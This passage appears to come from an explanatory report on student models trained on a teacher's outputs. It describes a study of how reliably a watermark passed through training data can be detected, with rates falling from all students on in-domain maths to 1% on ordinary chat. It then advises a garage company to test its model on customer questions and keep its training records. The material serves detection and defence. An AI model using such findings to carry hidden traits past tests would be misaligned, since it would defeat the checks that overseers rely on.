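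Testing the student measures the behaviour that users will meet, whatever its cause, but it could miss a trait if the questions are poorly chosen. Chang and colleagues looked for a watermark in the same 100 students using different kinds of question. With the easiest kind of watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they found it in all of the students when they used new questions from the maths collection that the students had trained on, but in 74% with another set of competition problems, 14% with school maths, 5% with programming and 1% with ordinary chat.

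The garage company should test its student on customers' questions before releasing it, since that is where a fault would do harm. Even if the student passes, the company has a reason to keep its records, because the same archive could affect a later student differently. If a fault appears, the company can use the records to identify other students trained on the same replies and test them before their customers find the fault.
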